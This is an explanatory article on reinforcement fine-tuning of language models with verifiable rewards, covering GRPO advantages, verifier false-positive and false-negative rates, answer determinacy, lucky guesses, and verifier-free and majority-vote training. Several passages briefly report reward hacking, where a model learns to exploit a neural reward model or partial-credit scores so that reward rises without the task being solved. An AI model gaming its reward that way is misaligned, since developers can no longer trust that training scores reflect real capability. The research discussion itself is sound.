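# Determinate answers in reinforcement fine-tuning of language models: reward clarity, training stability and transfer to instruction following

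## What is reinforcement fine-tuning, and what is a determinate answer?

Reinforcement fine-tuning (RFT) further trains a language model that can already write and answer questions. The model answers the same prompt several times, a grader scores each answer, and the training algorithm adjusts the model's weights (the numbers inside it that determine its behaviour) so that answers like the high-scoring ones become more likely. Supervised fine-tuning, the older and simpler method, trains the model to reproduce a finished answer word by word. RFT needs prompts and a way to tell good answers from bad ones, but no finished answers to copy.

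A sum can be scored against an answer key, but there is no key for a letter of condolence. When the score comes from a check against a key, a set of tests or fixed rules, researchers call the method reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, reports that RLVR now underpins most open reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer. It is less clear how much of that success depends on the tasks having well-specified right answers, and whether a model that improves at sums also improves at condolence letters.

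### One training step

In a school word problem, a baker fills 7 trays with 12 rolls each and sells 15 rolls. How many rolls remain? The answer key lists one number, 69.

The model first writes eight answers. It picks each word at random, weighted by the probabilities it has computed, so the eight answers differ. Suppose three correctly reach 69. Two leave out the sale and stop at 84, one adds the 15 instead of subtracting it and gets 99, and two contain multiplication errors and end with 57 and 71.

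Next, a short program extracts the final answer from each text. In *Tülu 3*, Lambert, Morrison and colleagues (2024) did this for GSM8K, a collection of grade-school problems much like the baker's, by taking the last number in the model's output. In *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the Chinese company DeepSeek told its model to put the final answer in a fixed place, such as a box, so that the program could find it. The program then compares each answer with the key and gives a score of 1 for a match and 0 for anything else, regardless of the working.

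A bare 1 or 0 does not settle how hard to push the model, since a right answer is worth more on a prompt that the model usually fails. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), the algorithm that Shao, Wang and colleagues introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024), therefore measures each answer against the others in its group. The result is the answer's advantage:

A_i = (r_i − mean(r_1, …, r_8)) / std(r_1, …, r_8)

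Here r_i is the reward of answer i, and std is the standard deviation, which measures how spread out the eight rewards are. The baker's group has three 1s and five 0s, so the mean is 3/8, or 0.375, and the standard deviation is √(0.375 × 0.625), about 0.484. Each right answer gets (1 − 0.375) / 0.484, about +1.29, and each wrong one gets (0 − 0.375) / 0.484, about −0.77. The eight values sum to zero, apart from rounding.

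The numbers shift with the difficulty of the prompt. A single right answer among eight would have earned +2.65. With seven right, each would have earned only +0.38, and the one failure −2.65. (If all eight score the same, every advantage is zero and the prompt produces no update.)

Shao and colleagues assign an answer's advantage to every token in it, where a token is a word or part of a word. The algorithm changes the weights so that the tokens of the three right answers become more probable and those of the five wrong answers less probable. Because it cannot determine which tokens earned the score, it also reinforces any unnecessary steps in an answer that reached 69.

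Two mechanisms keep the step small. The first, clipping, uses the ratio of an output's probability under the new weights to its probability under the weights that generated it. Once this ratio leaves a set range around 1, moving it further in the same direction does not improve the training objective. The second is a penalty for drifting away from a reference copy of the model, expressed as a KL divergence, which measures how much two probability distributions differ.

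The cycle then repeats with new prompts and new answers from the updated model. For R1-Zero, which DeepSeek trained with reinforcement learning alone, each step used 32 questions with 16 answers each, and training lasted 10,400 steps. *DeepSeek-R1* reports that accuracy on AIME 2024, a hard mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training.

GRPO uses the group mean mainly to save memory. Proximal policy optimization (PPO), the method it is based on, trains a second network, typically about as large as the model itself, to predict how much reward to expect, and GRPO removes that network. A simpler method, rejection sampling fine-tuning (also usually abbreviated RFT), trains only on the right answers. Shao and colleagues found that GRPO beat an online version of this method on a model with 1.3 billion parameters, and they attribute the result to the way GRPO reinforces or penalizes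 answers by different amounts. But their GRPO runs used scores from a learned model while the other method used a rule check, so the comparison changed more than one thing.

### Verifiers, reward models and their mistakes

The program that compared the baker's answers with 69 is a verifier, which is anything that decides during training whether an output counts as correct. Gupta and Joshi sort verifiers by what they compare the output with. Answer checkers extract a final answer and test whether it equals the reference. Execution-based checkers run the output, for example by running a program on a set of tests or checking a proof with Lean, a system for checking formal proofs. Model-based verifiers are language models that evaluate the output against a reference.

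A reward model is a language model trained to give any response a single number, higher if people would probably like the response better, without using an answer key. Developers train it on pairs of responses in which people have marked the one they prefer. Sometimes another model chooses instead. For the helpfulness part of R1, DeepSeek had its earlier model DeepSeek-V3 judge each pair four times, with the order of the two responses shuffled, and kept 66,000 pairs whose averaged scores clearly differed.

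A verifier can reward a wrong output, which is a false positive, or fail to reward a right one, which is a false negative. The baker's extractor can easily do both if it just takes the last number in the text. It would reject an answer ending "so 69 rolls remain out of 84", which is right, and accept one ending "somewhere between 60 and 69", which only gives a range. The false-positive rate is the share of wrong outputs that the verifier accepts, and the false-negative rate is the share of right outputs that it rejects. Gupta and Joshi write J for one minus both rates, which is the share of the true reward difference between right and wrong outputs that remains after grading.

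Whether a verifier has made a mistake depends on what the designer wanted to reward. Suppose a response reaches the correct answer, 69, through two errors that cancel. The reward is correct if the designer only wanted the right final number, but Gupta and Joshi point out that it is a false positive if the designer wanted sound reasoning.

### Agreed, checkable, unique

An answer is determinate when competent people, given the same information, would agree on whether it is correct. OpenAI's developer guide *Reinforcement fine-tuning* describes a practical test in which qualified experts work independently with exactly the instructions and information that the model gets. If they arrive at different answers, the task may be too ambiguous and may need rewriting.

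Agreement is distinct from two properties it is easily confused with: that a program can check the answer, and that only one answer is correct. Four tasks illustrate the differences among the three.

| Task | Do competent people agree on what is correct? | Can a simple program check it? | Is only one answer correct? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The baker's sum | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A program that must pass a set of tests | Yes | Yes | No |
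| A diagnosis from a clear case history | Yes | No | Yes, in many wordings |
| A poem about autumn | No | No | No |

Ten good programmers asked for a function that sorts a list would write ten different programs. All ten may be correct, and a set of tests can check them in seconds, though tests with poor coverage will also let some wrong programs through. Read literally, OpenAI's test would exclude this task because the experts did not converge on one answer. But they do agree on which answers are acceptable, and that is enough for the training loop because the verifier only has to judge outputs one at a time.

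The diagnosis has the opposite problem. Ten cardiologists given a textbook case will name the same condition, but one writes "heart attack", another "acute myocardial infarction", and a third adds which wall of the heart is affected. A program that requires an exact match rejects most of these answers, while one that only searches for the phrase also accepts "no sign of myocardial infarction". OpenAI nonetheless lists medical diagnosis as a good use for RFT, so grading it requires a more sophisticated method than string matching.

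Such tasks are common. In *Expanding RL with Verifiable Rewards Across Diverse Domains*, Su, Yu and colleagues (2025) looked at exam questions with reference answers. In mathematics, only 60.3% of these answers were single numbers or expressions that a rule could check fairly easily. Across a wider range of subjects, including medicine and law, the share was 45.4%. Examiners had settled on an answer to every question, but a simple rule could not reliably recognize the remaining answers when they were worded differently.

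Their remedy was to give the reference answer to a language model and ask it for a 1 or a 0. Two quite different models, GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, gave nearly the same verdicts. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance and has a maximum of 1, was above 0.86 for mathematics and above 0.88 for the other subjects. This is stronger evidence that the grading is consistent than that it is correct, since both models could make the same mistakes. Still, it suggests that a model verifier can make a diagnosis somewhat more checkable, though subject to the verifier's own errors.

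Many practical tasks have one part with a determinate answer and another that requires judgment. In a worked example from OpenAI, a model answers questions about a company's security policy with a label (yes, no or needs review) and a short explanation. A string comparison grades the label, and another language model grades the explanation between 0 and 1 against a sample answer. Each part supplies half of the reward. Similarly, if a prompt asks for a fourteen-line poem, a program can count the lines, but critics would probably disagree about whether the poem is good.

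### Where the method came from

Reinforcement learning came to language models through tasks that, like the poem in that table, have no determinate answer. The RLHF Book, an online textbook on reinforcement learning from human feedback, traces this history from deep reinforcement learning in 2017, through summarization in 2020, to OpenAI's InstructGPT in 2022. InstructGPT established the standard method, in which developers fine-tune a language model on example answers, train a reward model on human preferences, and then optimize the language model to score well on the reward model. They used a reward model because nobody could write down the goal directly.

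GRPO grew out of this tradition, although people now associate it with rule checks. Shao and colleagues introduced it in February 2024 to train a model on mathematics problems. They had answer keys, but they still scored the outputs, 64 per question, with a learned reward model. They used the results of rule checks to train that reward model. They thought comparing outputs within a group suited reward models well, because reward models typically learn from comparisons too. Accuracy rose from 82.9% to 88.2% on GSM8K and from 46.8% to 51.7% on MATH, a set of competition problems.

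Lambert and colleagues introduced the name RLVR that November with Tülu 3, a family of openly documented models. They kept the usual objective but replaced the reward model with a checking function that gave 10 for a correct output and 0 otherwise. They trained with PPO, not GRPO, on about 30,000 prompts, some from mathematics and some containing instructions that code can check. They cite earlier work that had used answer matching for mathematics alone, which they extended to a wider range of tasks and built into a general training pipeline. The gains were modest. On GSM8K, the model with 8 billion parameters improved from 84.3% to 87.6%, and the one with 70 billion stayed at 93.5%. The check alone also did better than the check combined with a reward model's scores.

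OpenAI announced a reinforcement fine-tuning service within weeks. *OpenAI's Reinforcement Finetuning and RL for the masses*, an article in the newsletter Interconnects, called it "extremely similar" to RLVR. This was an informed guess, since the writer had worked on Tülu 3 but was relying on a product announcement with few technical details. OpenAI has since begun to wind down the fine-tuning platform.

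DeepSeek made the approach famous in January 2025. It trained R1-Zero using GRPO and only rule-based rewards. An accuracy reward was based on checking boxed answers in mathematics and running competition code against test cases, and an equally weighted format reward was given for keeping the reasoning inside marked tags. DeepSeek did not use neural reward models for the reasoning tasks because it had found them prone to reward hacking in large runs, and because retraining them would have taken a lot of computing power. In reward hacking, the training reward rises but the behaviour it is meant to measure does not improve.

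R1-Zero mixed English and Chinese in its reasoning and was weak at writing and open-domain questions, which DeepSeek attributes to the narrow focus of the training. For R1, DeepSeek brought back reward models to cover general prompts. The second stage of reinforcement learning ran for 1,700 steps but used preference-based rewards only in the last 400, because DeepSeek found that training on them for longer could lead to reward hacking.

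## Why does a determinate answer give a clearer reward?

DeepSeek used rule checks for R1-Zero partly because models learn to exploit neural reward models. But a determinate answer helps even when the model isn't doing this. If people agree on what is correct and a program can recognize it, the grader makes fewer mistakes, so its scores are a better guide to which answers to reinforce.

### How grading errors shrink the signal

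Let r* be the true reward, which is 1 for a right output and 0 for a wrong one. The actual verifier gives a reward r, also 1 or 0, with a false-positive rate FP and a false-negative rate FN. Assume for now that its chance of a mistake depends only on whether the output is right, not on features such as wording.

The verifier rejects a share FN of right outputs, so a right output earns 1 − FN on average. A wrong output earns FP on average. The gap between them is 1 − FP − FN, which is J. One line covers both cases:

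E[r | r*] = FP + J × r*

The left side is the average reward for outputs whose true reward is r*. Setting r* to 0 gives FP, and setting it to 1 gives FP + (1 − FP − FN) = 1 − FN. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proves this relation for RLVR, and *Noise-corrected GRPO* (El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues, 2025) works out its consequences for GRPO.

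If the verifier for the baker's group of three right answers and five wrong ones has a false-positive rate of 10% and a false-negative rate of 20%, J is 0.7. Each right answer earns 0.8 on average and each wrong one 0.1, so the expected group mean is (3 × 0.8 + 5 × 0.1) / 8, or 0.3625. Subtracting the mean leaves +0.4375 for a right answer and −0.2625 for a wrong one. A perfect verifier would give +0.625 and −0.375, so the verifier's errors shrink both values to 0.7 times their proper size.

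The false-positive rate on its own has dropped out, because it adds the same 0.1 to every answer's expected score and to the group mean. In general, if a share p of the answers is right,

(FP + J × r*) − (FP + J × p) = J × (r* − p)

So J scales the whole signal. It equals 1 for a perfect verifier and 0 for one whose verdicts are unrelated to correctness. A verifier that accepts everything never rejects a right answer, but its false-positive rate is 100%, so its J is 0, the same as for a coin toss. When J is below 0, wrong answers earn more reward on average than right ones. If the error rates differ between prompts, the relation still holds with a separate J for each prompt, because GRPO only compares answers to the same prompt.

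Verifier errors flip individual scores between 0 and 1, so GRPO doesn't correct for them by dividing by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. That division would cancel the errors if they merely turned every reward of 1 into 0.7, since the standard deviation would shrink by the same factor. Suppose the verifier rejects one of the three right answers in a group of eight because it ends "so 69 rolls remain out of 84". The group now has two 1s and six 0s. The two accepted answers get an advantage of +1.73 instead of +1.29, and the rejected one gets −0.58, the same as the wrong answers. The update is about as large as before, but part of it now makes a right answer less likely.

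For this reason, El Mansouri and colleagues find that the expected GRPO update is scaled by J times the ratio of the true rewards' standard deviation to that of the rewards actually given. In the baker's group the two standard deviations are nearly equal, so the update shrinks to about 0.70 of its size under the true rewards. On a prompt that the model solves only 1% of the time, the same verifier would shrink it to about 0.23, because false positives create most of the variation in the rewards given.

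A higher learning rate could make up for the smaller expected update, but it would also enlarge the random part. Using more samples reduces the randomness.

### The price in samples

Suppose a useful habit, such as writing the subtraction on its own line, raises the chance of a right answer by a small amount d. Training reinforces the habit if answers that show it earn more than answers that do not. With an imperfect verifier, the expected difference in reward is only J × d. The rewards also vary from answer to answer, with variance μ(1 − μ), where μ = FP + J × p is the average reward. Averaging over n answers reduces the variation by a factor of √n, so the ratio of signal to noise grows in proportion to

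J × d × √n / √(μ(1 − μ))

For a perfect verifier, J is 1 and μ is p. Setting the two ratios equal and solving for the number of samples gives the relative cost:

cost = μ(1 − μ) / (J² × p(1 − p))

This is an approximation, since it ignores how differently individual answers move the weights. But it is good enough to compare verifiers.

Cai and colleagues counted the mistakes two verifiers made in grading 500 answers by Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a mathematics model, to problems in MATH-500, a subset of MATH. A rule-based checker rejected 52 right answers and accepted no wrong ones. One rejected answer gave a probability as 0.028672 where the key had the equal fraction 448/15625. A language-model verifier rejected 81 right answers, including that one, and accepted 168 wrong ones. In one wrong answer it accepted, Qwen2.5-Math-7B had miscopied the sum it was meant to compute and then written a long row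 of empty answer boxes.

The rule checker's errors are 10.4% false negatives and no false positives, and the language model's are 16.2% false negatives and 33.6% false positives. These are percentages of all 500 answers, though Gupta and Joshi quote them without the denominator. J needs the false negatives as a share of right answers and the false positives as a share of wrong ones. Subtracting the quoted percentages from one gives the share of correct verdicts, not J. That share is 0.90 (448 of 500) for the rule checker and 0.50 (251 of 500) for the language model.

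If half of the 500 answers were right, the rule checker rejected 52 of the 250 right answers, or 20.8%, and its J is 0.79. On the same assumption, the language model accepted 67.6% of the right answers and 67.2% of the wrong ones. Its J is 0.004, so its verdict was almost useless for telling them apart. No split of the 500 answers into right and wrong gives the language model a J above 0.04.

The difference in cost is enormous. With the rule checker, μ is 0.792 × 0.5, or 0.396, and the cost is (0.396 × 0.604) / (0.792² × 0.25), about 1.5 times as many samples as a perfect verifier would need. For the language model the formula gives about 55,000 times. That number has no precision, since changing a single verdict could cut it to a quarter, but it is fair to say that this verifier gave practically no signal on these answers. (Treating 0.90 and 0.50 as J would have given costs of about 1.2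 and 4, and the language model would have looked expensive but usable.)

Some learned graders perform better than this. El Mansouri and colleagues measured three reward models that score answers without an answer key, converting each score into an accept or a reject. They tested the two mathematics models on GSM8K problems and the third, RM-Mistral-7B, on programming problems. The formula above gives the number of samples needed at three different success rates.

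| Reward model | False positives | False negatives | J | Cost at 10% success | Cost at 50% | Cost at 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AceMath-7B-RM | 2.0% | 39.2% | 0.59 | 2.3× | 2.5× | 8.0× |
| Llama3.1-8B-ORM | 21.6% | 32.4% | 0.46 | 10× | 4.7× | 12× |
| RM-Mistral-7B | 53% | 23.3% | 0.24 | 49× | 16× | 38× |

AceMath-7B-RM rejects nearly two in five right answers, but its errors do little harm on hard prompts because it accepts so few wrong ones. When only 10 of 100 answers are right, a false-positive rate of 21.6% means that about 19 of the 26 accepted answers are wrong. This favours answer keys, because rule checkers that use a key err mostly by rejecting right answers.

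Training results support the theory only in part. Cai and colleagues trained four models with a rule checker and, separately, with a language-model judge. All four averaged higher over six mathematics benchmarks with the rule checker. Qwen2.5-Math-7B, for example, averaged 41.1% with the rule checker and 29.6% with the judge. In the runs by El Mansouri and colleagues, however, the reward model with the lower J gave better results. Llama-3.2-1B reached 64.0% on GSM8K with Llama3.1-8B-ORM as the grader and 52.5% with AceMath-7B-RM.

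The estimates of J may be too rough to rank these two. By the researchers' error bound, each could be off by about 0.11, so the ranges overlap. The researchers also made their wrong answers by changing numbers in right ones, and a model's real mistakes may be harder to spot. The verifier's errors may also depend on more than whether an answer is correct, in which case J does not fully describe the verifier. It seems safest to rely on J only for large differences, like the one between an answer key and a poor judge.

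### When experts disagree

All of this assumes that a true reward exists. Suppose a model must assign a diagnosis code to a doctor's note. Half of all qualified coders would choose code A, and half would choose code B. The answer key allows only one code, and the person who wrote it chose A.

If both codes are defensible but the key lists only A, every B is a false negative. A model whose right answers are evenly divided between A and B is rewarded for only half of them. J falls to 0.5 even if the program compares codes perfectly, and at a 50% success rate training requires three times as many samples. Listing both codes in the key would fix this.

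If the two camps of coders each think the other is wrong, the answer key cannot settle the disagreement. Suppose a model only ever answers A or B, and the verifier rewards A. The verifier is perfect by the standards of the coders who favour A, so J is 1. By the standards of those who favour B, it rewards every wrong answer and rejects every right one, so J is −1. The quality of the reward is undefined until somebody decides whose judgment counts, which is the most basic reason why a determinate answer gives a clearer reward.

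OpenAI's *Reinforcement fine-tuning use cases* recommends that tasks such as medical coding use labels defined by consensus among domain experts, because the grading signal becomes noisy without consistent agreement. If two careful people often disagree on the answer, it suggests rewriting the prompt, adding context or splitting the task into clearer parts. This works well when the disagreement comes from missing information. For example, two doctors may disagree on whether a patient's blood pressure is "under control" but agree once the prompt gives a threshold. If experts still differ when they have the same information, these changes work less well because the rewritten task may no longer be the one that mattered.

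Disagreement also differs from the random error in the algebra because the key stays the same each time the model answers. If the key lists A, the model is rewarded for A on every attempt and learns to give that answer to that prompt. Over thousands of prompts, arbitrary choices may average out like noise. But if the person who wrote the key always preferred the more specific code, the model can learn that preference and apply it everywhere.

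### Lucky guesses

A model can also earn a reward by luck. Suppose it reasons its way to the answer on 20% of its attempts at a multiple-choice question with four options, and otherwise picks an option at random. It will guess correctly on a quarter of the remaining 80%, which is another 20% of its attempts. The verifier therefore rewards 40% of all attempts, and half of those rewards are for lucky guesses.

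If the answer is instead a whole number from 0 to 999, as on AIME, a random guess has a one in a thousand chance of being correct. Then 20.08% of attempts earn a reward, and only about one reward in 250 comes from a lucky guess.

To calculate J, we count the true reward as 1 only when the model has reasoned its way to the answer. If it otherwise guesses at random among m options, the false-positive rate is 1/m and J is 1 − 1/m. The table gives the results for a model that can reason to the answer 20% of the time.

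| Possible answers | Attempts that earn a reward | Rewards due to luck | Sample cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 60% | 67% | 6.0× |
| 4 | 40% | 50% | 2.7× |
| 10 | 28% | 29% | 1.6× |
| 1,000 | 20% | 0.4% | 1.0× |

The bottom row is optimistic because real guesses are not evenly spread. A model that combines the baker's numbers at random (7 × 12 + 15, 7 × 12 − 15 and so on) will get 69 far more often than once in a thousand tries.

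On average, training still discourages guessing. With four options the mean reward is 0.4, so before GRPO divides by the standard deviation, a reasoned answer has an advantage of +0.6 and the average guess has 0.25 − 0.4, or −0.15. But an individual lucky guess gets the same +0.6 as a reasoned answer, because the verifier cannot distinguish them. The effect is worst on questions the model cannot work out at all, because every reward then comes from luck and the model can learn only which letter goes with which question.

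OpenAI therefore advises developers to make tasks "guess-proof", for example by dividing broad classes into subclasses or by asking for an open-ended answer. It also warns against skewed data. If 80% of the correct labels in a training set are "yes", a model that always answers "yes" gets 80% of the rewards, whatever the questions are. OpenAI's own example is not entirely guess-proof, because its security label has only three possible values. The written explanation, which determines the other half of the reward, is harder to guess.

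Replacing four multiple-choice options with free text nearly eliminates lucky guesses and so reduces false positives, but it increases false negatives because the checker can reject a right answer whose wording it does not recognize. Numerical answers largely avoid both problems, which helps explain why so much of this research uses mathematics.

### Some success to start from

Even a perfect verifier doesn't help if the model never succeeds, because when all eight answers in a group fail, their advantages are zero. A model that solves a problem 1% of the time will fail on all eight with probability 0.99⁸, or 92%, so only about one group in thirteen produces an update. OpenAI tells developers that RFT cannot improve a model that never succeeds at the task or one that already has the maximum score.

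Grading errors make such prompts worse than useless. If the model always fails but the verifier has a false-positive rate of 2%, about 15% of groups of eight answers will contain at least one wrong answer that the verifier accepts. When there is exactly one, its advantage is +2.65, the largest possible in a group of that size. The expected signal is zero, but each of these groups still changes the weights.

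Partial credit is one way to get a signal from failed attempts, and OpenAI recommends a smooth score over a pass/fail one. For a task such as extracting passages from a contract, the score can rise with the amount of correct text the model finds. But Cai and colleagues note that many RLVR systems use only 1 and 0 to make the verifier harder to exploit. Partial credit helps if the intermediate scores measure progress, but otherwise it gives the model more ways to earn reward without solving the task.

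OpenAI offers all of these rules as practical advice to customers, not as findings from controlled experiments. The advice on agreement, guessing and initial success is plausible because it fits the algebra well, but that fit does not show how much each rule matters in practice. OpenAI has closed the platform described in the advice to new users.

### Right answers from unsound reasoning

Giving credit for a lucky guess, or for a right answer reached through errors that cancel, is a grading error only if the designer wants to reward reasoning. J can measure how much such answers weaken the signal.

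Suppose 60 of 100 answers end in 69, and 50 of those follow from sound working while 10 result from luck or from errors that cancel. The verifier checks the final number perfectly, so J is 1 for that task. If it is used to judge the reasoning, it accepts 10 of the 50 unsound answers, which gives a false-positive rate of 20% and a J of 0.8. Improving how the program reads or compares numbers can't raise that J, because the program never examines the working. GRPO then reinforces every token in those 10 answers, including the faulty steps. Detecting the faulty steps requires a grader that reads the working, often another language model, which has its own false positives and false negatives.

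## What does a unique answer add to a checkable one?

Countdown is a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers, using each once, to reach a target. If the numbers are 1, 2 and 3 and the target is 6, both 1 + 2 + 3 and 1 × 2 × 3 are right. A program can check either answer instantly, but it has to evaluate the expression and confirm that each number appears exactly once. If it only compared answers with one stored solution, it would reject the other.

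The baker's sum has only one right answer, 69, so a program can fully check a response by comparing it with the answer key, without applying the rules, as long as it accepts the different ways of writing 69. Whoever builds the training set has to supply only one answer per question, whereas for programming tasks they would have to write a set of tests for each problem.

A unique answer also allows training without a verifier. If only one string is right, the model's probability of writing that string is its probability of being right, so this probability can serve as the reward. If right answers always match and wrong ones vary, the most common answer in a group of sampled answers is a reasonable guess at the right one, even without an answer key.

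### Using the probability of the reference answer

*Reinforcing General Reasoning without Verifiers* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2025) presents VeriFree, a method that uses the probability of the reference answer as a reward. The model writes its reasoning and stops before the answer. The training program then appends the reference answer and computes the probability that the model would have written it after that reasoning. This takes a single pass through the network, because the model doesn't have to generate the answer.

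Suppose the model multiplies 7 by 12, subtracts 15, and then has a 0.9 probability of writing "69". In ordinary RLVR, it would sample an answer and get a reward of 1 nine times out of ten and 0 otherwise, which averages 0.9. VeriFree gives it a reward of 0.9 directly. If the model adds the 15 instead, the probability of "69", and therefore the reward, may be only 0.02.

In general, for a question x, reasoning z and a reference answer y*, exact matching gives an expected reward of

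Σ_y P(y | x, z) × 1[y = y*] = P(y* | x, z)

The sum runs over all possible answers y, and the bracket is 1 for the reference answer and 0 for every other, so the only nonzero term is VeriFree's reward. The two methods therefore have the same objective and the same expected update. Zhou and colleagues also prove that VeriFree's update never varies more from sample to sample than the other method's, because it uses the exact average over answers instead of sampling one.

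Each update makes reasoning more likely if it leads to a high probability of the reference answer, and also makes the reference answer more likely after that reasoning. VeriFree weights the second effect by the probability of the reference answer, whereas two earlier methods always gave it full weight. Zhou and colleagues give the example of reasoning that ends in 7 apples when the right answer is 6. Full weight trains the model to write 6 after reasoning that leads to 7. VeriFree gives such a case little weight because the probability of 6 is low.

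The equality depends on only one string being correct. Suppose the reference is 8/5 and, after reasoning, the model writes 8/5 or 1.6 with the probabilities below.

| Reasoning | Writes 8/5 | Writes 1.6 | Reward if both count as right | VeriFree's reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound, in fractions | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.90 |
| Sound, in decimals | 0.05 | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| Careless, in fractions | 0.30 | 0.00 | 0.30 | 0.30 |

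VeriFree gives the careless reasoning a higher reward than the sound reasoning that uses decimals. Its reward is lower than the true reward by the total probability of all correct answers other than the reference, and that gap can differ between pieces of reasoning.

Zhou and colleagues limited this problem by keeping only questions whose reference answers were shorter than seven tokens and having another model filter out poor ones, which left about 61,000 questions from many subjects. They then compared VeriFree with training on the verdicts of a small language-model verifier. On MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test covering fourteen subject areas, a model with 8 billion parameters rose from 59.8% to 67.2% with VeriFree and to 65.9% with the verifier. A model with 1.7 billion parameters scored about the same with both methods, reaching 46.9% with VeriFree and 47.0% with the verifier. The verifier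 runs also included penalties for bad formatting and for answers of the wrong length, so the reward rules differed in more than one way. Still, the results suggest that short-answer questions don't need a separate model to grade them.

### Tolerating other wordings

Longer reference answers cause more problems because the probability of the whole answer is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so a single unexpected word can make it very low. *RLPR* (2025) reports that even a length-corrected product varied too much and was too sensitive to synonyms. It therefore uses the probabilities of the individual tokens, and Gupta and Joshi say that it averages them.

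Suppose a reference answer has three tokens, and the model gives them probabilities of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.01 because it gives a synonym for the last word a higher probability. The plain product is 0.008 and the length-corrected product is 0.20, but the average is 0.60, so averaging gives the model most of the credit for a right answer in slightly different words.

Averaging token probabilities can also give credit for wrong answers. Suppose the right answer is 15625, each digit is a token, and the model's reasoning leads to 15624. The first four digits then have probabilities near 1 and the last has a probability near 0, so the product is close to 0 but the average is about 0.8. When the reference has more than one token, the average also isn't the probability of a right answer, so VeriFree's derivation doesn't cover it.

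Gupta and Joshi nevertheless report that RLPR's reward agrees well with human judgments of correctness. They give it an ROC-AUC of about 0.90, compared with 0.61 for a rule-based verifier and 0.69 for a model-based one. ROC-AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one, so guessing would give 0.5. For a verifier that only accepts or rejects, it equals (1 + J) / 2 if ties count as half, so the rule-based and model-based verifiers would have a J of 0.22 and 0.38.

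ROC-AUC depends only on the order of the scores, though, while training also depends on their size. A right answer in unusual words may score above most wrong answers but much lower than an answer worded like the key, so training pulls the model towards the key's wording.

### Letting the model vote

VeriFree and RLPR don't need a verifier, but they still need an answer key. Test-time reinforcement learning (TTRL), which Zuo and colleagues introduced in 2025, needs neither. *Understanding and Mitigating Spurious Signal Amplification in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (Yu, He and colleagues, 2026) describes how it works. The model answers a question many times, the most common answer becomes the label, and every answer that matches the label gets a reward of 1. The method is called "test-time" because the model trains on the test questions themselves, without their answers.

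Voting relies on uniqueness even more than VeriFree does. If ten attempts at a Countdown puzzle contain six right answers in six different forms and two copies of the same mistake, the mistake wins the vote. *SARL* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) leaves TTRL, a voting method, out of its comparison on open-ended tasks because such tasks may have no consensus answer.

Training on majority labels works surprisingly well in mathematics. Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B on old AIME problems, once with true labels and once with majority labels. The average over four mathematics tests rose from 64.5% to 71.7% with true labels and to 71.1% with majority labels. The gap was wider on AIME 2025, the hardest of the four, where true labels gave 46.7% and majority labels 42.9%. In the runs by Yu and colleagues, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B rose from 32.7% to 73.0% on MATH-500. Some of that gain may come from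 learning to present answers in the expected format, which *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) mentions as one explanation for early gains in this kind of training.

The success is puzzling because the majority answer is often wrong on hard problems. Part of the explanation is that a wrong label can still produce mostly correct rewards. For example, in a group of ten answers, two might match a wrong label, seven might be other wrong answers, all different, and one might be right. The two matching answers are wrongly rewarded, and the right answer wrongly gets 0. The other seven also get 0, which is correct, so seven of the ten rewards are correct even though the label is wrong.

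A reward is incorrect only when the label is wrong and the model's answer either matches that label or is right. Suppose only 37% of labels are right, and on the remaining questions 10% of answers match the wrong label and 3% are right. Then 87% of the rewards on those questions are correct, and the overall share is 0.37 + 0.63 × 0.87, or about 92%.

That 92% overstates how good the rewards are. In the group of ten, the verifier rejects the only right answer and accepts two of the nine wrong ones, so its false-negative rate is 100%, its false-positive rate is 22% and J is −0.22. GRPO gives the two matching answers an advantage of +2.0 and the other eight −0.5. Seven of the ten rewards are correct, but training on them still makes the wrong majority answer more likely and the right one less likely. Training can improve the model overall because J is 1 on questions with right labels and only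 a little below 0 on questions with wrong labels, where the wrong answers are scattered.

GRPO's normalization makes wrong labels more harmful because it gives the most weight to rare successes. This weighting is appropriate with a true answer key, but a majority label has few matches only when the model's answers disagree, which is when Yu and colleagues found labels least trustworthy. When they removed the normalization, accuracy rose from 15.8% to 20.6% on AIME 2024 and from 73.0% to 75.0% on MATH-500.

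### Why self-made labels stop working

Majority labels contain no information from outside the model. He et al. prove that if the leading answer to a question stays the same and each update makes it more likely, its probability converges to 1, whether or not it is right. They tested this by training on single problems with 1,024 answers at each step. On one problem, the leading answer's share of the votes rose from 12.7% to 39.4% after ten steps and 99.8% after fifty.

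They call this sharpening, and it also occurs with rewards based on the model's confidence in its own words. In 25 runs on single problems with such a reward, the model's most likely answer went from wrong to right in two and from right to wrong in one. In the other 22, the model became more confident in what was already its most likely answer.

Sharpening also gradually removes the protection that scattered wrong answers provide. Once all the answers to a question agree, every reward is 1, and the rewards are correct only if the label is correct. In the example with 37% correct labels, the share of correct rewards would fall from 92% to 37% even if no labels changed.

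Real runs can end up even worse. He et al. trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on about 17,000 mathematics problems, using either majority labels or true ones. The majority labels did as well or better at first, but later accuracy on three competition tests fell while the majority reward kept rising. With Qwen2.5-1.5B, the share of correct rewards dropped to nearly zero by step 200. Sharpening alone would have preserved the labels that were right at the start, so majority answers must have changed from right to wrong during training. He et al. suggest that training on many problems shifts the model's behaviour as a whole, whereas training on a few changes only its answers to those problems.

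Their results on the size of the training set fit this explanation. Runs on 32 or 128 problems stayed stable for 600 steps, but runs on 512 or more did not. Training on 40 competition problems was also stable, which may be why TTRL does well when it trains on a small test. In another experiment, they trained on 32 problems for which nearly all the initial majority answers were wrong, and accuracy on two other tests still improved. The labels can't have taught the model the right answers to those problems, so a gain on a benchmark is weak evidence that majority labels are accurate.

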